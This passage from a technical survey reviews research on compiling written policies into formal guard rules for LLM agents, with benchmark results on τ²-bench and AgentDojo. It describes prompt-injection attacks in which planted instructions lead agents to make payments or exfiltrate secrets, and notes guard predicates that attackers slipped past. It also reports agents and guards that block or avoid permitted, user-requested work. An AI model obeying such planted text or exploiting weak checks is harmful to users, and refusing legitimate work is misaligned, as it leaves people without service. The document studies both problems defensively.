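The principal is whoever makes the request, and the resource is the booking. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit". A separate schema lists the actions and attributes that rules may use.

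### What a checker can find

Cedar's validator compares each rule with the schema, so it would reject a misspelt attribute or an invented tool. A second program, Cedar Analysis, turns the rules into formulas and looks for faults in their logic. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives these examples from an online shop:

| Fault | Rule | Problem |
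|---|---|---|
| It can never apply | Permit a refund if the customer's tier is gold and platinum | A customer has only one tier; the author meant "or" |
| It always applies | Permit a bulk discount if the quantity is at least 100, or below 100, or the customer is platinum | Every quantity meets one of the first two conditions |
| Two rules conflict | Permit refunds under $100 for gold customers; forbid refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers | The second rule cancels the first |

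Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In another AWS example, a shop gives a discount on orders of 50 or more items, except for limited editions. Somebody narrows the exception to limited edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited edition items would now get the discount, even though the extra condition looks stricter. The analysis reports that the new version is more permissive.

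None of these checks compares the rules with the policy document. If a handbook reserves refunds for platinum customers and the model writes "Gold" in the rule, the rule is still valid, can still apply, and may not conflict with any other rule. A checker can compare formal statements only with each other, so it can't detect this mistake unless somebody has also stated the correct requirement formally.

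### Generating Cedar with automatic feedback

AWS has built this kind of translation into Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the feature on 3 March. An administrator describes in plain English which tools an agent may call and under what conditions, and a language model writes the rules in Cedar. The software generates a schema from the tools' descriptions and validates the rules against it. Cedar Analysis then looks for rules that grant or deny everything or contain impossible conditions, and the model uses the results to correct the rules.

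When the administrator attaches the rules to a gateway that handles the agent's tool calls, another analysis checks the whole set for conflicts and rejects it if it finds any. The gateway also hides any tool that the rules would always deny, so the agent never tries to call it. AWS reports that the feedback makes the generated rules significantly more accurate, but publishes no figures.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), from the company Sondera, describes a similar loop with an added check on meaning. Ordinary code generates the schema, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes the rules from the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the policy documents. A "hard critic" runs Cedar's tools on the rules, allowing up to three retries. A "soft critic", made up of two calls to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checks whether the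 rules match the original text.

The paper is unclear about whether the rules must pass the soft critic before the loop ends. A caption says they must pass both critics, but the main text mentions only a quality threshold in the hard critic's step. Either way, the faithfulness check relies on another model's judgment.

Mondl and colleagues found in field testing that people tend to write overly restrictive policies in high-stakes settings, which can lead developers to turn off the protection. They rely on the soft critic to prevent this, but it may not be enough. In their test on medical records, they added rules that Claude Opus 4.7 had transcribed from the code of another research group's tools. Together with the generated rules, these blocked 94% to 100% of the runs that tried to change anything, depending on the setup.

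### AutoCedar's approved target

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives Cedar's checker a formal target for the policy to meet. A reviewer approves the parts of this target before a language model writes the policy. The reviewer may be a person or another language model.

In one example, a musician shares an album online. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download an embargoed track. Fans may stream released tracks, and the site denies everything else.

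AutoCedar first splits the document into sentences and tags each one. A model then proposes the schema in small pieces for the reviewer to approve. This step already involves interpretation. If the schema gave each user a role such as "band member", members of any band could download the album. In the researchers' run, the model instead linked each track to its album, the album to its band, and the band to its members. Vatsa and colleagues warn that no later check could have caught the error in the role-based schema.

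Next, the model works out how the sentences combine. Here there are two separate ways to qualify for a download, and the embargo restricts both. The model writes each requirement as a short Cedar condition, and the reviewer sees it in plain English beside its source sentence. From the approved conditions, ordinary code calculates "floors", which are requests the policy must allow, and "ceilings", which limit what it may allow:

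floor 1 = band member AND not under embargo

floor 2 = producer AND not under embargo

ceiling = floor 1 OR floor 2

The ceiling equals the combined floors because the document rules out every other way to download a track. If a document doesn't make clear whether its list is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer. If the list is incomplete, only explicit restrictions such as the embargo form a ceiling, and the policy may allow or deny anything between the floors and the ceiling.

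The model then writes the full policy, and Cedar's checker tests whether the policy allows everything in the floors and nothing outside the ceiling. To show a failure, the researchers deleted the embargo rule by hand, and the checker produced a counterexample in which the producer downloads an embargoed track. AutoCedar sent this to the model with an instruction to tighten the policy. When a policy fails a floor, the instruction is to loosen it. The floors and ceiling stay fixed, so the model can't pass by weakening them, as it could with VeriGuard's contracts.

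Vatsa and colleagues point out that combining the floors produces a policy that passes every check calculated this way. If the list is complete, the approved conditions therefore determine what the policy means before the model writes it. The final search is needed only for targets from elsewhere, such as those in the researchers' own benchmark of 221 tasks. AutoCedar met the target in all 221, but the tasks supply both the schema and the target, so they don't test how well it interprets a document.

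Two other experiments do. One used 200 requirements with gold policies, and counted an answer as right only if it permitted exactly the same requests as the gold policy. The other used 316 access requests based on requirements for course registration, conference management and health records. Both compared AutoCedar with the same model, GPT-6-Luna, writing the policy directly:

| Measure | Direct generation | AutoCedar |
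|---|---|---|
| Policies equivalent to gold | 132 of 200 (66.0%) | 178 of 200 (89.0%) |
| Requests the generated schema could express | 253 of 316 (80.1%) | 270 of 316 (85.4%) |
| Requests expressed and decided correctly | 109 of 316 (34.5%) | 268 of 316 (84.8%) |

The large gap in the last row comes mainly from the health records, where direct generation used broad categories and decided only 51 of 189 expressible requests correctly. On the other two collections, direct generation was right on 58 of 64, and AutoCedar was right on all 89 that its schemas could express.

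AutoCedar's failures show that a policy can pass every check and still be wrong if the target itself is wrong. Of the 200 runs, three didn't finish and another 19 failed this way, which is about one in ten of the verified policies. Most of these policies were too permissive. In 16 cases, the target required the policy to allow requests that the gold policy denied. In two it excluded requests that the gold policy allowed, and in one it did both.

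Real documents would probably produce more errors. A language model wrote the 200 requirements from structured specifications, and Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that this made them more explicit than ordinary requirements. Fourteen people also compared finished policies and preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers. But they had no part in approving the targets, so the study doesn't show how often a human reviewer would notice a wrong condition.

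### Rego and generated tests

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used engine for enforcing rules in cloud software. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a pipeline at Apple that translates individual sentences, such as "Nurses are allowed to read prescriptions", into Rego. A language model extracts six elements: the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose. The pipeline checks these against an organisation's list of valid values and generates the code. It then runs a style checker, compiles the code and tests it.

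The pipeline accepted 389 of 485 access control statements as clear enough to translate, and 371 of the translations compiled. Of the compiled policies, 82.2% passed a generated test in which the policy should allow a request, and 98.9% passed one in which it should deny a request. The high pass rate on the deny test is weak evidence that the policies are correct, because they deny by default and a policy that denied everything would always pass. Only 305 of the 485 statements (63%) became policies that compiled and passed the test for an allowed request.

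Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of the failures to the tests rather than the policies. They may be right, since the share passing the first kind of test fell to 62.1% when simple rules, rather than a language model, generated the tests. But, as with ToolGuard, the tests and the policy come from the same reading of the text, so a mistake in that reading would affect both. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to separate the two.

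### Datalog and back-translation

Cedar considers one request at a time, but many clauses depend on what happened earlier. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses Datalog, a language that derives new facts from known facts and rules. Its system, FORGE (first circulated as PCAS), records each message, tool call and result, along with the earlier events that may have influenced it.

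Suppose an agent reads a malicious document, opens a secret file and then tries to email an outsider. One Datalog rule marks the document as untrusted, and another extends that mark to anything that depends on it, however many steps later. Similar rules mark the secret file and anything that depends on it as secret. A final rule blocks any external email that carries both marks. If the email depended only on a public document, FORGE would allow it.

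The airline's clause on basic economy flights becomes a rule like this, slightly simplified:

```
Deny(a) :-
  is_tool(a, "update_reservation_flights"),
  r = tool_arg(a, "reservation_id"),
  ReservationHasCabin(r, "basic_economy"),
  FlightsBeingChanged(r).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the commas mean "and". The rule denies action `a` if it calls the update tool for a basic economy reservation and changes the flights. The last condition is needed because the airline lets these customers upgrade their cabin through the same tool. The NOMOS rule for this clause, as Yu and colleagues describe it, checks only the cabin, so it would wrongly block an upgrade.

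With hand-written rules, FORGE raised the average success rate of three agents on τ²-Bench's airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%. On tasks where it blocked nothing, the average was 84.8% with and without it, so the improvement came from the tasks where it intervened. The median check took less than a millisecond.

Palumbo and colleagues also built a pipeline that writes the Datalog automatically, with four checks on the translation:

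1. A model rewrites the policy as numbered requirements, each with a single condition for allowing, denying or changing an action. Every generated rule must cite a requirement, and every requirement must have at least one rule. This is the coverage check.
2. A model sees a rule and its number, but not the requirement's text, and describes in English what the rule does. The pipeline then compares this description with the requirement. This is back-translation, the faithfulness check. Hiding the source makes it less likely that the model will read the intended meaning into a badly written rule.
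3. The pipeline examines recorded runs to see whether the rules' assumptions about the data are right. A rule that looks for the wrong label on a customer's messages, for example, would never apply but would cause no error.
4. A model reads the original policy and judges each action in recorded runs. The pipeline revises the rules until they give the same verdicts, or until it attributes a disagreement to a mistake by the judge.

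The paper reports how well agents performed under five separate translations of the airline policy, on three tasks that the pipeline hadn't used, with five attempts per task. The agents succeeded in 89.3% of attempts on average, compared with 100% under the hand-written rules. Two translations also reached 100%, but the worst reached only 66.7%. The paper gives no percentages for coverage or faithfulness.

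Seven of the eight failures were wrongly blocked cancellations on one task. The generated rules required every customer to give an acceptable reason for cancelling, or to confirm the cancellation in their latest message. Under the airline's policy, the reason matters only if the customer relies on travel insurance.

The judge missed this because the recorded runs contained only three attempted cancellations, all of which broke the policy. A rule that blocked every cancellation would have matched the policy in all three cases. The judge and the translator also used the same model, so both could misread the policy in the same way.

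Back-translation should have been able to expose the error, and Palumbo and colleagues don't explain why it didn't. The model may have introduced the mistake when it numbered the requirements. If it turned "insurance covers the reason" into a separate requirement, a rule requiring an acceptable reason would match it exactly. Also comparing the English description with the original passage would guard against this.

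### Checking calls with a solver

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) translates the same airline policy into SMT-LIB, the standard input language for solvers that handle logic and arithmetic together. When the agent proposes a call, a language model extracts the relevant facts from the conversation and the call's arguments. The Z3 solver then checks whether the facts, the policy and the statement that the call is allowed can all be true together. If they cannot, the system blocks the call and tells the agent which constraints conflict.

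The researchers tried four ways to produce the translation. Asking a language model to write it directly gave code with syntax errors and undefined symbols. Returning Z3's error messages to the model fixed the syntax, but the resulting 50–60 lines left out many essential constraints. An automated reasoning tool from AWS produced about 600 lines, which covered around 95% of the policy according to a language model's estimate.

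That version still allowed forbidden cancellations. It represented the 24-hour clause as

booked within 24 hours → cancellation allowed

where the arrow means "implies". If a customer booked 36 hours ago, the left side is false and the implication holds whether or not the cancellation is allowed. The solver is therefore free to make "cancellation allowed" true, and the call goes through. The translation has to close off the other cases:

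cancellation allowed ↔ (booked within 24 hours OR airline cancelled OR business class OR insurance covers the reason)

The double arrow means that each side implies the other. In Cedar, the one-way rule would have been safe, because Cedar denies anything that no rule permits. Policy documents often leave this kind of exclusion unstated, so a translation that is correct in one language can be wrong in another.

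The fourth method added custom prompts and manual corrections to the AWS tool's output. With the corrected constraints, the share of invalid state-changing calls fell from about half to 29%, though the agent also made fewer correct calls. Overall success rose only slightly but was more consistent. Between one attempt and four, the success rate fell 26% with the solver and 40% without it.

Winston and colleagues found some of the loose constraints by running the benchmark and repairing what failed. They then reported results on the same benchmark, so a policy that nobody had debugged this way would probably do worse.

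### What a proof leaves out

Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, go further and generate proofs. Their system monitors a model as it works, extracts the facts it needs and runs a verifier for each relevant rule. In one version, a language model writes three things in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs: a formal specification of the policy, the verifiers, and a proof that the verifiers match the specification. For each rule, the proof establishes that in every possible state

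the verifier reports a violation ↔ the state breaks the specification

A person then has to review only the specification, which should be easier to read than the verifiers' code. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the model.

As with VeriGuard's contracts, the proof doesn't show that the formal version matches the policy document, because a proof can only relate statements that already have an exact formal meaning. Someone could write a second formal version of the policy and prove that it agrees with the first, but whether the second version matches the prose would be just as uncertain. Agreement between two separate versions is useful evidence but not proof, because both could contain the same misreading.

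For example, a telecom rule in τ²-Bench lets the agent add "at most" 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, but Bhat and colleagues found from recorded runs that the benchmark requires exactly 2 GB. A specification that allowed any amount up to 2 GB would be faithful to the text, and Lean could prove a verifier correct against it, but the verifier would wrongly accept 1 GB. Even a careful comparison of the specification with the policy would miss this error, because the policy itself is incomplete.

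The researchers tested the verifiers on the telecom tasks with a small open-weight agent, Qwen3-30B, which had all the tools and the customer's information from the start. The agent scored 32.17% without verifiers, 83.77% with the Lean verifiers and 87.70% with manually checked Python verifiers. The Lean verifiers did not outscore the Python ones, but their proofs largely replaced manual checking of the code.

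Most of the gain came from outside the policy document. Python verifiers based on the policy alone raised the score only to 42.11%. Adding rules learned from recorded failures raised it to 71.10%, and the rest of the gain came from a small model that read each task and listed the tool calls the task should need.

*Soteria* (2026) formally verifies an agent's plan before any of it runs. The program verifier Dafny checks that each call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible path obeys the policy specifications. This could prevent cases where a guard stops an agent partway through a task.

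### Choosing a language

Cedar and Rego suit clauses that depend only on the current request, such as who may call a tool and with which arguments. The surrounding software must supply any other facts the rule needs, such as the cabin and booking time for a cancellation. The source of a fact also matters. In AWS's discount example, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter, while the order quantity comes from the model's tool call.

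A checker needs a record of earlier events to enforce clauses about confirmation, approval or repeated actions. Datalog and the linear temporal logic used in ShieldAgent can both express such clauses. AWS has also extended Cedar into a language called Dogwood, whose rules can refer to earlier events in the same session. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if somebody approved the sale of the same stock, in the same quantity, within the past hour. The natural-language authoring tool now generates Dogwood too, according to AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

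Rules that require approval should link it to a particular action. FORGE's hand-written airline rules accept a confirmation from anywhere in the earlier conversation, for any reservation, so a customer's agreement to one change could satisfy the check for another.

Translating policies into Dogwood has its own difficulties. When a rule counts refunds, the count includes the one the agent is requesting, so a clause that allows at most three refunds should become a rule that blocks a request when the count exceeds three. A model that assumed the count covered only earlier refunds would block at three and refuse the permitted third refund. Counts also restart with each session, and the caller chooses the session identifier, so a counting rule can't limit a customer's refunds across several conversations. Time windows can't exceed 24 hours. Support for rules about what must eventually happen,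 which are needed to express duties to act, was still planned when InfoQ (2026) reported on the language's release.

Arithmetic doesn't always require a solver. Cedar can compare a refund with a limit, and both Dogwood and FORGE's version of Datalog can keep running totals. One FORGE policy for a coding agent blocks further edits once more than 1,000 lines of changes are waiting for a security scan. If all the numbers are known when the agent makes a call, ordinary evaluation gives the same verdict as Z3.

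A solver is more useful before deployment, when the numbers are still unknown. For example, the airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, and a solver could search all combinations of flights and passengers for a case in which the rules require two different amounts. AgentCore uses a solver while people write and attach the rules, and simple evaluation while the agent runs.

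## Finding defective rules before they are enforced

Formal languages such as Cedar and Lean need their own analysers and provers, but much simpler checks can find many bad rules. Yu and colleagues built NOMOS to find out what goes wrong when software enforces extracted rules exactly as a model wrote them. They compiled τ²-bench's airline and retail policies and counted the defects with checks that use no solver, prover or language model.

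### What the model can write

A NOMOS rule is a record with five fields: an identifier, a type (prohibition or precondition), the tools it guards, a predicate, and the policy sentence it came from. The model completes the phrase "block when" with a condition from a closed list rather than writing code, and ordinary code works out the type from the condition. An earlier version let the model phrase rules freely, and some were backwards and blocked the permitted case, much like the "only authorized users" example in ShieldAgent's prompt. Yu and colleagues report that the fixed wording eliminated this mistake.

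Besides the predicates and their code, people prepare two small tables. The first, Enable, lists the tools that can clear a blocking condition. For "the user has not been authenticated", these are the two retail tools that find a customer's ID. The second, Reads, lists the call arguments that each predicate inspects, such as the reservation number for "the cabin is basic economy". The checks compare these names with the tools' descriptions, which takes milliseconds.

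Yu and colleagues extracted the rules with gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model that a company can run on its own servers. They took a separate majority vote over its five runs for each combination of type, predicate and tool.

### Rules that cannot work

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer first, by finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer. The blocked tools included the two that find a user ID, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone. NOMOS detects this by looking for guarded tools that also appear in the predicate's Enable entry. It removes those tools from the rule, which in this case still guards ten others.

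The airline policy requires confirmation before changes to the booking database. The model attached this requirement to eight tools that only look things up or calculate, so the agent would have needed a customer's confirmation to check a flight's status. NOMOS restricts confirmation rules to calls that change state.

Other rules depended on an argument that the tool doesn't have. The retail policy requires the agent to collect all the items to be changed into a list before making the call. The model applied this requirement to the tools for changing an order's address and payment method, which don't take a list of items. The predicate has nothing to evaluate, and Yu and colleagues say such a rule would block the tool permanently. NOMOS removes the tool from the rule.

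The model also wrote airline rules that required authentication, although the airline has no tool for authenticating anyone. That condition can never be met, so NOMOS drops these rules. It also drops rules that cover all tools if it can't narrow them to specific tools.

The table shows what happened to every candidate:

| Outcome | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from five extractions | 79 | 53 |
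| Blocked the tools that would satisfy it (repaired) | 0 | 4 |
| Required confirmation for reading (repaired) | 5 | 0 |
| Read an argument that the tool lacks (airline dropped, retail repaired) | 8 | 1 |
| Had a condition that nothing could meet (dropped) | 5 | 0 |
| Covered all tools (dropped) | 11 | 2 |
| **Total with a structural defect** | **29** | **7** |
| Appeared in too few extractions (dropped) | 3 | 1 |
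| Duplicated another candidate (merged) | 42 | 45 |
| Rules enforced | 10 | 5 |

Structural defects appeared in 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail candidates. None of the 132 candidates referred to a tool that doesn't exist, so checking only for invented tool names would have caught none of these defects.

These counts include repeats because five extractions from one policy produce many of the same rules. The model also repeats its mistakes. Five of the eight airline candidates with a missing argument attached the same insurance clause to the same tool. The model probably made this mistake in every run, in which case a majority vote would keep the rule.

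### What happens without the checks

Yu and colleagues measured the effect of each check by running a new set of extractions, saving the candidate rules and turning off one check at a time. They counted a rule as inoperable if it blocked the only tools that could satisfy it, if no tool could satisfy it, or if its predicate read an argument the tool lacked.

| Checks | Airline rules | Inoperable | Retail rules | Inoperable |
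|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| All except self-blocking | 8 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| All except missing arguments | 10 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| All except impossible conditions | 9 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| None | 14 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The definition of "inoperable" closely matches three of the checks, so the zeros in the first row aren't surprising. The last row is more informative because it shows that, without any checks, more than half of the rules in each domain could not have worked, and one retail rule would have made every conversation fail. Yu and colleagues didn't run an agent under these unchecked rules, so the effect of the other inoperable rules on customers is unknown.

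The experiment also shows that chance affects which clauses become rules, even after voting. With all the checks on, new extractions from the same policies by the same model produced eight airline rules and four retail rules, compared with ten and five the first time.

A stronger model made fewer mistakes but still made some. Yu and colleagues compiled the airline policy with a frontier model for $1.02. Six of its 91 candidates referred to an argument that the tool lacks. One of the 15 compiled rules required authentication for all 14 airline tools, which would have blocked every call. NOMOS repeats most of its checks when it loads a rule file, and this second round caught the rule. The paper doesn't explain why the compiler let it through.

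The agent passed 46.4% of its airline attempts with the remaining 14 rules, 47.6% with gemma's ten rules, and 42.8% with 16 rules that Yu and colleagues wrote by hand. There are only 50 airline tasks, so these results can't establish which rule set is best.

### Replaying recorded conversations

A rule can pass all of these checks and still forbid the wrong thing. While developing NOMOS, Yu and colleagues compiled the telecom policy, which says to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The model produced a rule that blocked payment requests while the customer had an overdue bill, which is the only time the agent should send one.

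They found this by replaying recorded conversations in which the agent had no guard. For each rule and tool, they counted the calls the rule would have refused in conversations where the agent passed the task. The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The model had also attached the same predicate to the tool for resuming a suspended line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. NOMOS therefore flags a rule for a particular tool, so a reviewer can remove the bad binding and keep the good one.

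The replay needs no model calls or invented tests, unlike the checks that Zwerdling and colleagues generate for ToolGuard's code. But a company would need recordings of an unguarded agent and a way to tell which conversations ended well.

NOMOS flags any binding that would have refused at least 90% of such calls. Yu and colleagues set the threshold below 100% because the faulty telecom binding had let two calls through. They report catching no other faulty binding this way, so there is little evidence that 90% is the right threshold. Among the final airline rules, the confirmation rule had the highest refusal rate, at 83.3% (five of six bookings). That rule reflects a real clause, but an unguarded agent often skips the confirmation and still passes the task.

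The replay also has limitations. It detects rules that block too much, but it doesn't flag a rule that never blocks anything. It can't assess a binding if the recordings contain no relevant calls, as with the confirmation rule for sending compensation certificates. After a refusal, it keeps following the recorded conversation, whereas a real agent might ask for confirmation and try again.

### Defects that remain

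NOMOS checks for deadlocks one rule at a time, so it can miss two rules that work separately but block each other. Suppose one rule blocks order lookups until the agent has authenticated the customer, and another blocks the authentication tools until the agent has looked up an order. Neither rule blocks the action that would satisfy it, but together they prevent the agent from doing either. Yu and colleagues built a pair of rules with this kind of fault from NOMOS's own predicates, and the software loaded them without reporting a problem.

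A fairly simple calculation could find such loops. It would list the tools that no rule blocks, then keep adding tools whose conditions can be met by the customer or by tools already on the list, until there are no more to add. Any tool left out would be permanently blocked. NOMOS's Enable table already contains much of the information needed.

NOMOS's checks also miss errors of meaning, such as the basic economy rule's block on permitted cabin upgrades.

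In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 rules in Lean for τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom policies. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them by hand. As with VeriGuard, the proofs don't show that the rules match the policy. The code that supplies the facts can also be wrong. The guard stopped 1,702 calls, but 72 of them broke no rule and were stopped because that code mishandled prices.

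Testing what a rule does in practice requires examples with known answers. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) learns its rules from feedback that labels each of an agent's past actions as one to allow or refuse, and does not use a policy document. A language model proposes changes to the rules, and a program rejects the new set if an "allow" rule and a "refuse" rule could both apply to the same action. The system also counts how many past decisions the change would turn from right to wrong.

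Even then, a new rule stays inactive until it has enough support. If s labelled actions agree with the rule and c disagree, VEPA models the rule's error rate as

error rate ~ Beta(α + c, β + s)

where α and β represent the starting assumption. The rule becomes active once an upper limit on this error rate is low enough. For example, if α and β are both 1 and the 95% upper limit has to be below 10%, the rule needs 28 agreeing actions and no disagreements. VEPA deactivates it if later feedback pushes the limit back up.

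Nguyen and colleagues found that removing the program that checks proposed changes lowered F1 by 0.13, while activating rules immediately lowered it by 0.03. NOMOS could use similar evidence to test the meaning of its rules, but people would have to label individual calls because τ²-bench only scores whole conversations.

### Results on airline and retail tasks

Yu and colleagues tested the compiled rules with gemma-4-26B as the agent, running each of the 50 airline tasks five times and each of the 114 retail tasks four times. They counted violations with separate hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail, which they also audited. If they had counted violations with the enforced rules, the guard would have looked almost perfect by definition.

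| Measure | Airline, no guard | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no guard | NOMOS, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke a clause | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Calls that broke none | 119 | 113 | 423 | 542 |
| Attempts passed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Attempts passed with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

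On the airline tasks, the guard mainly removed violations rather than compliant calls. State-changing calls fell by two thirds, but the number that broke no clause fell only from 119 to 113. In retail, the number of calls that broke no clause rose by more than a quarter. Most of the retail blocks were for missing confirmation, which the agent could fix by asking the customer and trying again. Nearly all of the remaining violations come from clauses or tools that the compiled rules don't cover.

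The violation rates depend on how much a customer's "yes" covers. In the main results, each yes covers one change, so an agent that announces two changes and gets a single yes commits a violation when it makes the second. If one yes covers everything the agent announced, the unguarded violation rates are 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail. With NOMOS, they are 2.6% and 5.3%.

Violations are much rarer when the confirmation clause isn't checked. Sankar and colleagues replayed 1,390 unguarded conversations and found at least 33 forbidden calls that had changed data, but they could not check consent. The missing consent check explains only part of the gap, because their agents were different models and they didn't count calls that the tools rejected.

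NOMOS also requires a new confirmation if a change fails. In one conversation, the customer approved a booking, but the call failed because of a formatting error. The agent fixed the error and retried without asking again, so the guard blocked the second call. The agent then blamed a "system restriction" and transferred the customer to a human. Yu and colleagues defend the rule because an agent could drift from what the customer approved over several retries. But here the agent was retrying the same booking, and a guard that compared the two calls could have let it through.

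The effect on task success is less clear than the effect on violations. The airline improvement is statistically significant for pass^2, pass^3 and pass^4, but not for pass^1 or pass^5. None of the retail differences is significant. The last row of the table shows what Yu and colleagues call safe completion, which counts only attempts where the agent passed the task without breaking a clause. Safe completion improved significantly in both domains, but the retail gain nearly disappears if one yes can cover several changes.

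The airline scores may also reflect how many tasks require the agent to do nothing. *PolicyGuard* counts 24 of the 50 tasks as refusals, so an agent that never changed any data could pass up to 48%. When Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B as the agent with the same rules, its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, but it made only 28 changes in 250 attempts, so at least 89 of its 117 successes involved no change. The number of its calls that broke no clause also fell from 54 to 26. For this model, much of the benefit probably came from preventing changes on tasks that needed none.

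The Lean rules reduced success more in retail, from 73.9% to 66.0% averaged over five Qwen models, even though the agents received an explanation with each block. Two of the rules are stricter than the benchmark's policy, which may explain some of the drop. Across the three domains, 164 of the blocked calls failed only those two rules.

Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard's verifier, which uses a language model. It did about as well as NOMOS on the airline tasks, with no significant differences in success. The verifier made 347 model calls over 250 conversations and lengthened the average conversation from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds, while NOMOS made no model calls and took about three microseconds per decision. When the researchers switched the verifier to a model on their own server, pass^5 fell to 16.0%, compared with 32.0% for NOMOS.

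### When the agent has to act on what it reads

AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests whether agents obey instructions that an attacker has planted in the data they read. Its four suites of tasks cover banking, travel, the workplace chat service Slack, and a workspace with email, calendars and files. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each suite.

They acknowledge that several clauses in the Slack, travel and workspace policies name what the attacks target. They also rewrote part of the banking policy after its first version interfered with ordinary tasks. These results are therefore weaker evidence about compiling an organisation's own documents than the τ²-bench results, which used policies that already existed.

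| Suite | Successful attacks, no guard | Successful attacks, NOMOS | Ordinary tasks completed, no guard | Ordinary tasks completed, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The main rules in all four suites check where the target of an action came from. A payment must go to somebody the user named or has dealt with before, and an email must go to an address the user gave. This works well for banking, where users mostly pay such people. In Slack, however, a user might ask the agent to summarise an article a colleague posted and send it to the team. The agent has to find the link in a message, as it would an attacker's link, so the guard blocks both. The losses in Slack and the workspace are statistically significant, while those in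 banking and travel are not.

A defective rule can also fail without anyone noticing. In the AgentDojo version of NOMOS, a prohibition has no effect if the argument it reads is missing. The model wrote a rule against unknown recipients whose predicate reads an argument called `recipient`. The email tool in the travel and workspace suites calls this argument `recipients`, and several Slack tools have no such argument, so the rule never blocked calls to these tools.

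Yu and colleagues added a check that finds these mismatches and substitutes a broader predicate. In Slack, this repair alone reduced successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none. Because the rule now took effect, the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%.

Some rules pass every structural check but are weaker than their clauses. In banking, no attack succeeded, but in 8 of 288 attacked runs the guard allowed a payment that the attacker had caused, which went to somebody in the user's payment history instead of the attacker. The clause requires the user to have asked for the change, but the predicate treats any payment to a known recipient as requested. In travel, an attacker got the agent to create a calendar event. The guard allowed it because the user had asked the agent to send an email, and the predicate checked only that the user had asked for some change.

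### Using the rules to train the agent

A guard's verdicts can also serve as training data. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, attempt AgentDojo tasks under attack, then replayed each attempt through the compiled rules. Yu first trained the model on its own successful attempts that broke no rule. The second step used pairs of attempts at the same task, one that succeeded without a violation and one that ended at a forbidden call. Yu trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred example than the rejected one.

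Yu compared several ways of choosing the rejected examples and tested each model, without a guard, on tasks it had not trained on:

| Rejected examples | Attempts with a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Failures with no violation | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Any failures | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Successful attacks | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
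| Attempts with a forbidden call | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

Training on the guard's verdicts produced the fewest violations, but the same rules were used to label the training data and to count the violations. Attack success is a more independent measure because AgentDojo scores it separately. On that measure, the model trained on the guard's verdicts did about as well as the one trained on successful attacks, and only slightly better than the one trained on any failures. Training on the verdicts has the advantage that nobody has to identify the attacks.

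The improvement carried over to unfamiliar tasks. Training a model only on banking and travel reduced its workspace violations from 34.8% to 16.7%. With the guard still in place, the fully trained model needed it in 8.8% of attempts, down from 39.2% before training.

Some of this improvement came from avoiding tools altogether. The trained model stopped creating calendar events in travel tasks, even when the user had asked for them. Its success on travel tasks that required a change fell from 64.3% to zero. A similar experiment on τ²-bench's airline tasks, with labels from the hand-written rules, produced an agent that made no changes in 60 conversations. It still passed 31.7% of them, compared with 21.7% for the untrained model.

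Yu admits that three of the bindings used for training do not match their clauses. Two, for creating travel events and deleting workspace emails, check only that the user asked for some change. The third should prevent the agent from forwarding private content to addresses the user did not name, but it checks for unfamiliar links in the message. Training doesn't count the harmful calls that these bindings miss as violations, so it doesn't teach the model to avoid them.

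Other rules penalised legitimate work. The predicate for "the user asked for a change" looks for any of twelve words or phrases, including "update", "schedule" and "send", but not "add". When a user asked the agent to add an event to a calendar, the guard treated the event as unrequested. Of the 71 successful training attempts that the rules marked as violations, 26 contained a refused change that the user had requested. Yu recommends replaying an untrained model's attempts before training to find such errors, but used the rules unchanged in these experiments.

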